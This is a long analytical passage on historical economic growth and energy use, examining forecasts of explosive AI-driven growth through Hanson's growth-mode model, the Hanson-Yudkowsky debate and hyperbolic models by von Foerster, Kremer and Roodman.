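Britain's output growth eventually rose from 0.67% a year in 1700–60 to 2.36% in 1830–56, about three and a half times as fast. Growth in total energy and growth in output per person each rose about fourfold from their early eighteenth-century rates. A forecaster could get a multiple of 34 by comparing growth in output per person after 1822 with the trend before 1663, but that again means dividing by a number close to zero. Britain's record is therefore a precedent for growth rising to perhaps four times its previous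 rate over several generations. Precedents for larger multiples have to come from longer comparisons or from later growth in other countries.

Some causes of Britain's long delay would not affect software. Workers had to cast, haul and assemble every steam engine, and an owner might keep an old one running for decades. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and a company can give all its online customers a better version on the same day. Steam also started in one small part of the economy, whereas software that could do most office work would be useful in nearly every industry from the start.

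Other causes of the delay could easily recur with AI. Steam raised growth only after engineers had made engines far more efficient and investors had paid for mills and railways. AI also needs expensive chips, data centres and power stations, and firms have to reorganise their work around it. The two-sector arithmetic applies to software as well. If AI services grow quickly while their price collapses, their share of the economy could stay small for a long time. Britain's 120 years are a poor estimate of how long AI would take, but they show that a technology can be on its way to transforming an economy while national growth barely changes.

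## World energy and output since 1870

By 1870 industrial growth had spread beyond Britain. Coal, steam and railways were spreading through western Europe and North America, and oil, electricity and cars followed over the next hundred years. World output grew by nearly 5% a year in the decades after the Second World War, the fastest rate on record, and growth then slowed to about 3%.

### Growth before and after 1973

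Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, estimates the world's yearly energy use since 1820, including food, firewood and feed for working animals. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, does the same for output. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that output has grown 14-fold in 75 years. Removing the growth that Maddison found up to 2000 leaves growth of about 2.9% a year since then.

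| Period | World energy, per year | World output, per year | Energy growth for each 1% of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 1973–2000 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Since 2000 | 1.9% (to 2020) | about 2.9% (to 2025) | 0.7% |

The last row is the roughest for output, because the Institute may weight countries differently from Maddison. Its energy figure also ends in a pandemic year, and stopping in 2019 raises it to 2.2%. In 2025 energy supply grew by 1.7%, to just over 600 exajoules. (An exajoule is a thousand petajoules, and this total leaves out food and feed.)

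The early figures for both energy and output are uncertain. Food, firewood and feed made up three-quarters of Malanima's energy total for 1870, and for most regions he had to estimate them from typical use per person. If his estimates of these three were 20% too low for 1870 but correct for 1913, energy use grew by about 1.8% a year between those dates instead of 2.2%. Only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and later scholars reconstructed the output figures for the rest.

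The postwar peak also appears in a second series, from the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*. Energy use in that series grew by 4.5% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 1.9% from 1970 to 2000, compared with 4.1% and 2.0% in Malanima's.

The break is sharper in energy per person. Dividing Malanima's totals by his population figures gives a world average of 14,000 kilocalories a day in 1870, 29,000 in 1950 and 47,000 in 1973. The average was still only 48,000 in 2000, but Malanima gives a figure of 57,000 for 2016. Asia accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in total energy use between 2000 and 2019.

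The same table gives a world average of only 10,000 for 1820. That looks implausibly low beside Morris's 36,000 for the Yangzi delta, but Malanima leaves out building materials and other raw materials, which Morris counts. If Malanima is right, energy per person rose almost fivefold worldwide between 1820 and 2000, close to the sixfold rise in Morris's Western series since 1800.

Oil explains part of the slowdown. According to the Energy Institute, world oil use had been growing by 7.8% a year before October 1973, when the exporting countries' cartel, OPEC, began setting its own prices and cut off several large customers. Growth in oil use fell to 2.2% a year. After a second shock in 1979 oil use shrank, and it took ten years to recover. But oil prices fell steeply in the mid-1980s, and world output growth did not return to 5%. (It should have kept rising if growth speeds up with the size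 of the economy, as hyperbolic models assume.)

### The frontier barely sped up

A better explanation is that the countries furthest ahead had never grown that fast. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, from the UN's climate panel, breaks down Maddison's estimates of growth in output per person:

| Region | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1980 | 1980–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
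| Western Europe | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Asia | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| World | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Most of the postwar boom came from Europe and Asia. Europe was rebuilding and adopting American methods, and its growth slowed as it caught up with the United States. Growth in the richest group rose only from 1.6% to 2.2%, and then fell.

Growth in the United States has been steadier still. Davidson reports that output per person grew about 2% a year over 150 years, with the Great Depression as the only real exception. That growth multiplied output per person nearly twentyfold, so electricity, oil, cars and computers plainly mattered. Each raised growth while it spread, and another was under way as it finished spreading, which kept growth at a steady 2%. Without these technologies, growth would presumably have faded.

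The American record is a slightly misleading guide to growth at the frontier, meaning the most advanced economy of the time, because some early American growth was catching up. Britain still had higher output per person in 1870, and the United States had overtaken it by 1913, according to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*. Britain's trend growth in the mid-nineteenth century was only about 1% a year, by Crafts and Mills's estimate. The growth rate of whichever country was ahead roughly doubled between the middle of the nineteenth century and the twentieth, perhaps partly because of electricity and oil. It has not risen further in about a century, despite all the inventions since.

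### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson explains the change with a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop from about 1880. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. Machines and ideas could still accumulate, but on their own they did not reinforce each other strongly enough to make growth accelerate.

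This accounts for the end of the acceleration. It doesn't explain why growth stayed near 2% when the number of researchers was growing exponentially, as it has for the past 80 years. Davidson's answer is that ideas get harder to find. A simple version of the models he relies on is

g = cR / A^β

where g is the growth rate of technology, R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and c and β are constants. A higher β means that past discoveries make the next ones harder. For g to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as R. If researchers increase by n a year, that happens when

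g = n / β

If β is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. Each time technology doubles, the next 1% of progress takes four times as many researchers. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress gradually slows.

World population figures fit the first half of this explanation badly. Population grew 0.8% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 1.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, so the growth rate more than doubled after the loop had supposedly broken. The explanation works only if most ideas came from rich countries, where births had fallen. That is plausible for the early twentieth century, when few people elsewhere had laboratories or engineering schools.

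The second half has better support, since far more people do research than in 1950 and growth at the frontier is no faster. But the model doesn't imply a growth rate of 2% in particular. The rate depends on how quickly countries moved people into research, and they can't do that forever because they will run out of people. Davidson therefore treats stagnation as a real possibility for this century, along with explosive growth if AI systems could replace the missing researchers. If he is right about the cause, the long run of 2% growth is decent evidence about economies that depend on human researchers, but much weaker evidence about other economies.

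### How fast countries have caught up

The fastest sustained growth in large economies has been catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy adopts technology already in use elsewhere. On Maddison's estimates, Japan's output grew by 9.3% a year from 1950 to 1973. South Korea's grew by 8% or more a year for about three decades from the early 1960s. China's grew by about 10% a year from 1978 to 2010 on official figures, though Maddison thought the true rate up to 2003 was nearer 8%. An economy growing by 10% a year doubles in just over seven years.

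Energy use grew at similar rates. Japan's more than doubled between 1965 and 1973, which requires average growth of at least 9% a year. South Korea's rose more than tenfold between 1971 and 2010, and China's grew by about 9% a year in the 2000s. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie finds that annual growth in energy use across Asia rose from 0.6% before the Second World War to 4.4% after it.

Few countries sustain growth close to these rates. *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern, 2016) compared 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. Output per person grew by 1.8% a year in the median country and by 5.7% in the fastest-growing one. The fastest growth in energy use per person was 8.1% a year.

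The United States briefly grew faster during the Second World War. Its output rose by about 12.5% a year from 1940 to 1945, while energy use in North America rose by about 5%. Conditions were unusual, because the Depression had left workers and factories idle and the government bought whatever the factories could make. Output fell sharply when the war ended. The 12.5% figure is also less exact than it sounds, because military goods such as bombers are hard to value when the state is the only buyer.

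How could Japan or China build so much so quickly? The standard equation for capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment, is

growth of capital = s × (Y / K) − δ

where s is the share of output that a country invests, Y is output, K is the capital stock and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a country invests 40% of its output, has capital worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5% of it a year. Its capital grows by 0.4 / 2.5 − 0.05, or 11%. A rich country that invests 20% and has capital worth three years of output manages only 1.7%.

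People have built whole industrial economies growing at roughly 10% a year with ordinary workers and machines. For capital to grow by 30% a year, the first country would have to invest 87.5% of its output, unless each unit of capital became far more productive.

A rich country couldn't match China's growth just by investing 40% of its output. As it added machines, each one would contribute less, because its workers would already have most of the equipment they could use. Y / K would fall, and growth with it. A poor country can postpone this problem by buying better machines that already exist, while at the frontier somebody has to invent them first. The IPCC report adds that poorer countries can skip outdated technology, while old equipment holds richer ones back.

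An AI boom could resemble catch-up growth in that companies already know how to build data centres and power stations, and could build many more without inventing anything. But a rich country would also need new and valuable uses for them, which it can't copy from anyone else.

### How energy and output came apart

World energy use grew about as fast as output before the First World War and has grown more slowly than output since. Fossil fuel use kept pace with output until 1979, according to the Energy Institute, but over the past decade it has grown by 1% a year while output has grown by 2.7%.

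Csereklyei and colleagues measured the income elasticity of energy use, the percentage change in energy use that goes with a 1% change in income. They compared countries at five dates, adjusted incomes for local prices and included firewood, which many earlier studies had left out. The elasticity was 0.69 in 1971, 0.72 in 2010 and never above 0.74 in between. A country 10% richer than another therefore used about 7% more energy per person.

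Worldwide, energy per person grew by 0.7% a year over those four decades and output per person by 1.8%, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio is below 0.7 because energy use per unit of output fell fastest in the biggest economies, including the United States and China. American energy use per person has been essentially flat since the early 1970s. Some of these big economies had started out using unusually large amounts of energy for their income, so part of the fall brought them closer to other countries. Csereklyei and colleagues think too few countries have separated growth from energy use to change the overall pattern. They also found that, on average, energy use per unit of output didn't improve in countries that didn't grow.

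These elasticities allow a rough estimate of the energy that explosive growth would need. If output per person grew by 30% in a year:

| Elasticity | Growth in energy use | Time for energy use to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 0.4 | 11% | 6.6 years |

So 30% output growth need not mean 30% energy growth, but it would still take a great deal of energy. Even the growth rate in the lowest row is faster than China's in the 2000s, and it would have to happen worldwide.

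To hold energy growth to 10% a year while output grew by 30%, output per unit of energy would have to rise by 18% a year. The largest fall in energy per unit of output in any year since 1965 was 3.3%, in 1980, when oil prices were rising sharply. Efficiency has room to improve, because only about a third of the world's energy supply ends up as useful heat, light or motion. But even if engineers eliminated every loss, the threefold gain would by itself cover only about four years of 30% growth. After that, people would have to produce more value with the same useful energy. Software might allow that, though computers also use energy.

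Some recent progress also comes from how energy is counted. The Energy Institute counts all the fuel that goes into a power station, of which about 41% becomes electricity, but treats wind and solar power as 100% efficient. Replacing a coal plant with solar panels therefore cuts measured energy use by more than half, even if people use the same amount of electricity. Electricity use is growing faster than total energy use, and rose by about 3% in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) describes the same pattern. A forecaster who looks only at primary energy could miss how much more electricity an economy needs.

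The ratio can also move the other way, as it did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, when energy use grew faster than output. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *New Perspectives on Growth and Sustainability*, warn that AI could have a similar effect, because companies will adopt a profitable machine even if it wastes energy. The worry is reasonable but based on an analogy, and they say the data to test it don't exist yet.

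The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett doubts that energy and output have really come apart at all. Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, argues that energy use depends on everything civilisation has ever produced, because people need energy to maintain what they built in the past. His equation is

a = λC

where a is the rate of energy use, C is all past world output added together, and λ is a constant. From 1970 to 2010 the ratio of a to C averaged 7.1 milliwatts per 2005 dollar and varied by only about 1%, although yearly output more than tripled.

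If he is right, energy use grows each year by the fraction Y / C, this year's output divided by all past output. Suppose that fraction is 2% now and output starts growing by 30% a year. Energy growth would reach only about 6% after five years, because the new output would be small compared with everything produced before. It would reach 15% after ten years and 28% after twenty. Output could grow faster than energy use for a while, but the two growth rates would eventually converge.

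The constant ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total of all past output rises smoothly whatever happens in a particular year, and forty years is a short test for two quantities that both rose. The capital stock, a more usual measure of accumulated wealth, grew nearly eightfold between 1970 and 2019, while energy use less than tripled. Garrett's equation also implies that output is proportional to the yearly increase in energy use. In Malanima's figures, world energy use fell slightly in 1980, 1981 and 1982, so the equation gives negative world output for those years.

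## Hanson's forecast from a sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to an internet mailing list, Hanson suggested that the world economy might switch to a faster kind of growth within about fifty years, and that its doubling time would then be between one month and four years. By May 2000 he had reduced the likely doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson divides the past into growth modes and asks what the next one would look like if it resembled the others, so the forecast doesn't depend on any particular technology.

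### Fitting the modes

Hanson started with DeLong's preferred series for world output. He replaced its oldest population figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points.

His first model adds together several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate:

W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here W is world output, t is time in years, each A is a starting level and each D is a doubling time. A fast-growing term starts out negligible and eventually far exceeds the rest. The best fit used four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error by Hanson's measure was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004.

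Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. So he tried a formula that economists use for things that can partly replace one another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how readily the new mode replaces the old. If a is 1, this is the plain sum again. If a is very large, C is simply whichever of the two is bigger, so the switch is instant. The effect of a small a is easier to see in the growth rate:

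growth of C = w × (growth of y) + (1 − w) × (growth of x), with w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The new mode's weight, w, rises from 0 towards 1 as y outgrows x. With a at 0.094, the value Hanson found for industry, y has to outgrow x a thousandfold just to raise w from 50% to 66%. The fitted model has three modes, and Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Times faster than the mode before | a |
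|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 | 0.094 |

The high value of a for farming makes sense to Hanson because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. The date of 2020 for the change to industry is odder. The programmer Hal Finney, who commented on a draft in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), at first thought a date of 2019 was a typo. The date is so late because the change is gradual in this model, and the new mode was still smaller than the old one in 2000.

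### How the two weeks come out

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that every speed-up is a draw from the same distribution. Each past ratio is then a sample of what the next one might be. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the sums are short:

- 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks
- 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks
- 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks

(Hanson gives 2.1 for the first, a difference of rounding.)

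Hanson gets the date by assuming that modes also double a similar number of times before being replaced. The farming term doubled 7.6 times while it was the largest ((4856 + 2020) / 909), and the hunting term doubled 8.9 times. Counting the same numbers of 6.3-year doublings from 2020 gives 2068 and 2076, each within a year of his dates of 2067 and 2075.

He also counted doublings another way, by how far each mode raised world output above what the older modes would have produced alone. On that count, industry had already gone through more doublings than either farming or hunting, and the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Two of his four dates had already passed when he wrote. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the method.

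Hanson sketched a scenario in which such a transition first becomes noticeable in 2041 and, by 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He called these suggestions "fantastic" and admitted it was hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but argued that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

The four-term model gives a much less precise forecast, because its ratios imply a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson preferred the CES version, but it has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 1.8%. So the choice between two weeks and four years depends largely on whether the 58-year term was a real growth mode. It was the largest term from 1730 to 1903, when coal and steam were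 spreading, so it is not obvious that it should be excluded.

### Two tests on the past

Hanson checked his models by fitting them again to the data up to 1900 and predicting the following century.

| | Growth in world output, 1900–2000 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum | 35-fold | 3.6% |
| CES model | 22-fold | 3.1% |
| DeLong's series | 37-fold | 3.7% |

The CES model fell short mainly because it dated the start of industry's dominance to about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

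This is an impressive result for a curve fitted to such rough data, but the test wasn't fully independent, because Hanson knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he chose the form of the models. The test also covers only growth within a mode that had already begun, whereas the forecast is about a mode that hasn't begun yet.

A closer test is to ask what the same method would have predicted for industry. Somebody in 1700 with Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming would have had two ratios, 152 and 246. Dividing 909 years by each gives a next doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years. That is close to the fitted 6.3, and within a factor of about four of the 15 years in which output was actually doubling by 2000. For the date, the forecaster would have counted 8.9 or 16 farming doublings from 4856 BCE and arrived at about 3200 or 9700 CE. The method would have got the speed roughly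 right and missed the date by more than a thousand years. (Getting the speed right is the same fact as the three ratios being similar, so it adds no new evidence.)

### Growth since 2000

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, but the model does not predict growth that fast yet. Putting Hanson's fitted values into the growth formula gives 2.6% a year in 1900, 5.1% in 2000 and 5.8% in 2025, and growth would not reach 10% until about 2200. World output has grown by about 2.9% a year since 2000.

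Actual growth should be compared with the model's 5.1% to 5.8% a year, and it was well below that too. The model implies that output should have grown 3.8-fold between 2000 and 2025, but it only roughly doubled. DeLong's series also includes his adjustment for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly over two centuries. Adding the same amount to growth since 2000 raises the actual increase to about 2.4-fold, still far below 3.8-fold. The four-term model is closer, but its implied increase of about threefold is also too high.

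Twenty-five years is a short time in which to test a model that covers two million years, and growth has always deviated from the model in booms and slumps lasting centuries. Still, no one had ever observed the six-year doubling time. It was the pace the model's curve would eventually approach if the growth rate kept rising, but the growth rate has fallen.

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson still wrote that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. By 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that output was approaching a steady doubling time of about 15 years, and he found little sign in Maddison's data that growth had accelerated recently. He now estimated that past speed-ups had multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250, and forecast that after the next one the economy would double in a week to a month.

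Those numbers are inconsistent. A doubling time of 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. A range of a week to a month makes sense only if the starting doubling time is still about six years. Correcting this makes the forecast about three times slower, though output that doubles every three months still grows 16-fold in a year.

### How little two or three ratios can show

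The three ratios in the CES model are strikingly alike. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a bell curve, a range that should contain the next one 19 times out of 20 is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past ratios, m is the mean of their logarithms, s is the standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that rises steeply as n gets smaller. For three ratios t is 4.3, and the next speed-up should lie between about 40-fold and 760-fold. Starting from 6.3 years, the next doubling time would be between three days and eight weeks.

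But one of the three ratios compares the growth of animal brains with that of human output, and Hanson accepts that these are not directly comparable. Without it, n is 2 and t is 12.7, because two ratios, even similar ones, give almost no basis for estimating how much a third might differ. The range of doubling times then runs from 12 years, which would be slower than the fitted industrial mode, to 49 minutes.

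The ratio for farming is also uncertain. Hanson fitted his hunting mode to a handful of population estimates spread over two million years, and the geneticists he relied on said only that they could not reject exponential growth over that time. Growth in the farming mode, with a doubling time of 909 years, was 246 times as fast as in the hunting mode, but only about twice as fast as among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado, whose numbers doubled every 1,700 years. Those foragers were probably unusual, but if population growth sped up before farming began, Hanson's boundary between the first two modes is in the wrong place, and the ratio doesn't measure the effect of farming.

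Hanson chose the number of modes after looking at the data, partly by whether the curve looked right. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that people who model long-run growth, including Hanson, rarely address in a systematic way how to measure how well a model fits. A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed sex, multicellular life, the first tools and writing as further shifts. Another reader answered that Hanson was using the best hard data available and that such shifts are hard to see in it. A third replied that they happened before the data begin. There is therefore plenty of freedom in choosing which modes to include, and the forecast is very sensitive to that choice.

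In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson responds to the problem of the small sample by saying it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we can see. That is a reasonable argument for taking another speed-up seriously, but it doesn't justify a figure as exact as one to three weeks.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

In June 2008, Hanson's blog post *Outside View of Singularity* presented the growth modes as an outside view. He warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition would be an exception. Yudkowsky objected, and the two argued for months in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

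Yudkowsky thought the outside view works for things like building projects, where the causes stay much the same from one case to the next. He did not trust a trend to continue once its cause had changed. For example, human engineers had doubled the power of computer chips every couple of years, but he would expect that pace to increase if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering. By the same reasoning, growth rates produced by human brains are a poor guide to an economy run by something else.

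He illustrated the point with two possible inventions. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would cut the economy's doubling time to something like seven years. He expected an AI able to redesign itself to easily beat a one-month doubling time. He saw no sense in predicting a one-month doubling time for both.

Hanson replied that he wasn't claiming the cause made no difference, and that his estimate was for the next big innovation, whatever that turned out to be. This is a fair answer, but it undermines the precision of his forecast, because a forecast that averages over causes as different as a mild drug and a self-improving machine ought to cover a very wide range of doubling times.

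The two also disagreed about what belongs on the list. Yudkowsky thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI under one word came close to assuming the conclusion. He compared self-improving AI only with the origin of life, and said he had not even thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson argued that every comparison leaves out some details, and should be judged by whether the features it keeps suit its purpose. A hammer resembles a mask if you want to hang it on a wall, but not if you want to know how hard it is to carry. He had taken his categories from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely made up his own.

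In June, early in the dispute, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory that history speeds up most when something, such as writing or science, improves the process of invention itself. Hanson objected that writing can't have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He added that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied in November that he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that better design need not show up in numbers at all. For example, if wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more food, there may be fewer wolves.

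Yudkowsky is more convincing than Hanson on whether a trend can be extrapolated across a change of cause. But his theory makes no predictions about growth, so it can't supply a rival forecast, and he offered none beyond expecting things to go faster. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which is far more doubt than most summaries of the forecast convey.

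Yudkowsky later called this sort of dispute "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he noted that another blogger had put the same event in a different class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson objected in the comments that his case had always rested on more than a projection from the last three jumps.

### Whether a common cause could recur

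If the modes share a cause, the small sample matters less. In the 2000 paper, Hanson suggests that each mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology, and becomes possible once the previous mode has grown that far. His later post *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes a study in *Science* that modelled one such threshold. In its simulations, groups of early humans kept complex skills only where they lived densely enough to learn from one another. Hanson added that it wasn't clear this made the human population grow any faster until farming arrived. A threshold would explain why jumps occur, but not why they should all be of similar size.

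In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that the next jump in growth will probably come from something that affects nearly the whole economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looked for an innovation that could replace or greatly improve human labour, and thought human-level machine intelligence would qualify. This argument doesn't depend on the growth modes, so it could hold even if their sequence is a coincidence.

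Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, keeps the idea of successive ages but drops the exact ratios. World growth was below a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under farming, and a few percent under industry, so a fourth age might bring sustained double-digit growth. He thinks AI is the best candidate to start it. This forecast needs much less support from the data than one in which output doubles in weeks.

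Crawford and Hanson differ most over how long the switch to AI-driven growth would take. Hanson noted that each past switch to a faster growth mode took less time than the old economy needed to double, which would now mean less than about 15 years. Crawford starts from the same history, in which farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. He expects AI to take decades, because people in the old economy have to carry out the change.

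Hanson may since have moved further towards expecting a slow transition. On the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the guests said that Hanson likes to extrapolate from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which puts full automation centuries away. This is a second-hand account, and the guests disagreed with the conclusion. Extrapolating that share is an outside view, as is extrapolating from growth modes, but the growth modes put the next transition within a century.

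## Forecasts from continuous acceleration, and the dispute over them

Hanson's forecast assumes that the growth rate changes in jumps. On the rival reading, the growth rate rose steadily as the world economy got bigger. Such growth is hyperbolic, meaning that output would reach infinity on a particular date if the trend continued.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

The best-known of these dates is 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

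In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows. Humans can talk to one another and cooperate. Von Foerster and colleagues compared a cooperating population to a single player in a game against nature, and suggested that the player gets stronger as more people join. The growth rate would then rise with population. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

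N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

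The formula did well at first. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, while Kremer's table has 5.3 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the formula's forecast in 1994. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the failure to the 1990s, but the Slate Star Codex post *1960* dates it to 1961.

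Those dates differ partly because one is based on the number of people and the other on the growth rate. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By the 1980s growth was slower than the formula required, but population had been above the formula's figure and took some years to fall below it. For the start of 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people, roughly 25 times the real number.

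### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave the pattern an economic explanation. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve technology faster. He combined this with a Malthusian economy:

- output: Y = A × p^α, with the amount of land fixed
- growth of technology: g × p
- population: whatever number keeps income per person at subsistence

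Here A is the level of technology, p is population, g is research productivity per person, and α, which is less than 1, measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Income per person is A × p^(α−1). If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same income. In general,

growth of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output feeds more people.

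Kremer's own figures fit this rule well after 1800 and badly before:

| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |

Between 1800 and 1960, population and its growth rate both rose about 3.5-fold. Between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, population rose 34-fold, but its growth rate less than doubled.

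Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those that started with larger populations went on to have faster technological change. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on a single data series for the whole world, but there are very few isolated societies to compare.

Discoveries may also get harder to make as technology advances. Following a suggestion by Charles Jones, Kremer showed that population growth might then be proportional to something like p^(2/3) instead of p. Growth would still speed up as population rose, but less sharply.

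### Why any B above zero leads to infinity

Forecasters usually write the general rule with output in place of population:

growth rate = s × Y^B

where s is a constant and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B. If B is zero, the factor is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential.

If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the total never exceeds 2,000 years, however many doublings follow. With a smaller positive B, the doubling times shrink more gradually but still by a constant fraction, so they also add up to a finite time.

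The exact date takes one more step. The rule means that dY/dt = sY^(1+B). Let x = Y^(−B). Then dx/dt = −sB, which is a constant, so x falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. But x can be zero only if Y is infinite. The time left is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

| B | Growth rate after output doubles | Years to infinity, starting from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | never |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
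| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 1 | 6.0% | 33 |

### Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B from twelve thousand years of world output. He multiplied the population figures Kremer used by estimates of income per person, mostly Maddison's, starting from a subsistence income of $400 a year. The resulting output estimates rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

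Most earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated any departure from it as an isolated error. But if growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth afterwards. Roodman therefore added a random shock at every instant and let each one affect what followed:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the feedback from size to growth. δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, dW is the random shock, and σ sets how large the shocks are. He chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he accepts that it may not accurately reflect how random history was.

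Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He used it to simulate twenty histories from 10,000 BCE. Output went to infinity by 3000 BCE in one of them, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. When the model starts from the real output of 2019, the median date at which output goes to infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

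Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the date. When Roodman raised or lowered the oldest output figures by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. Recent data matter much more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019.

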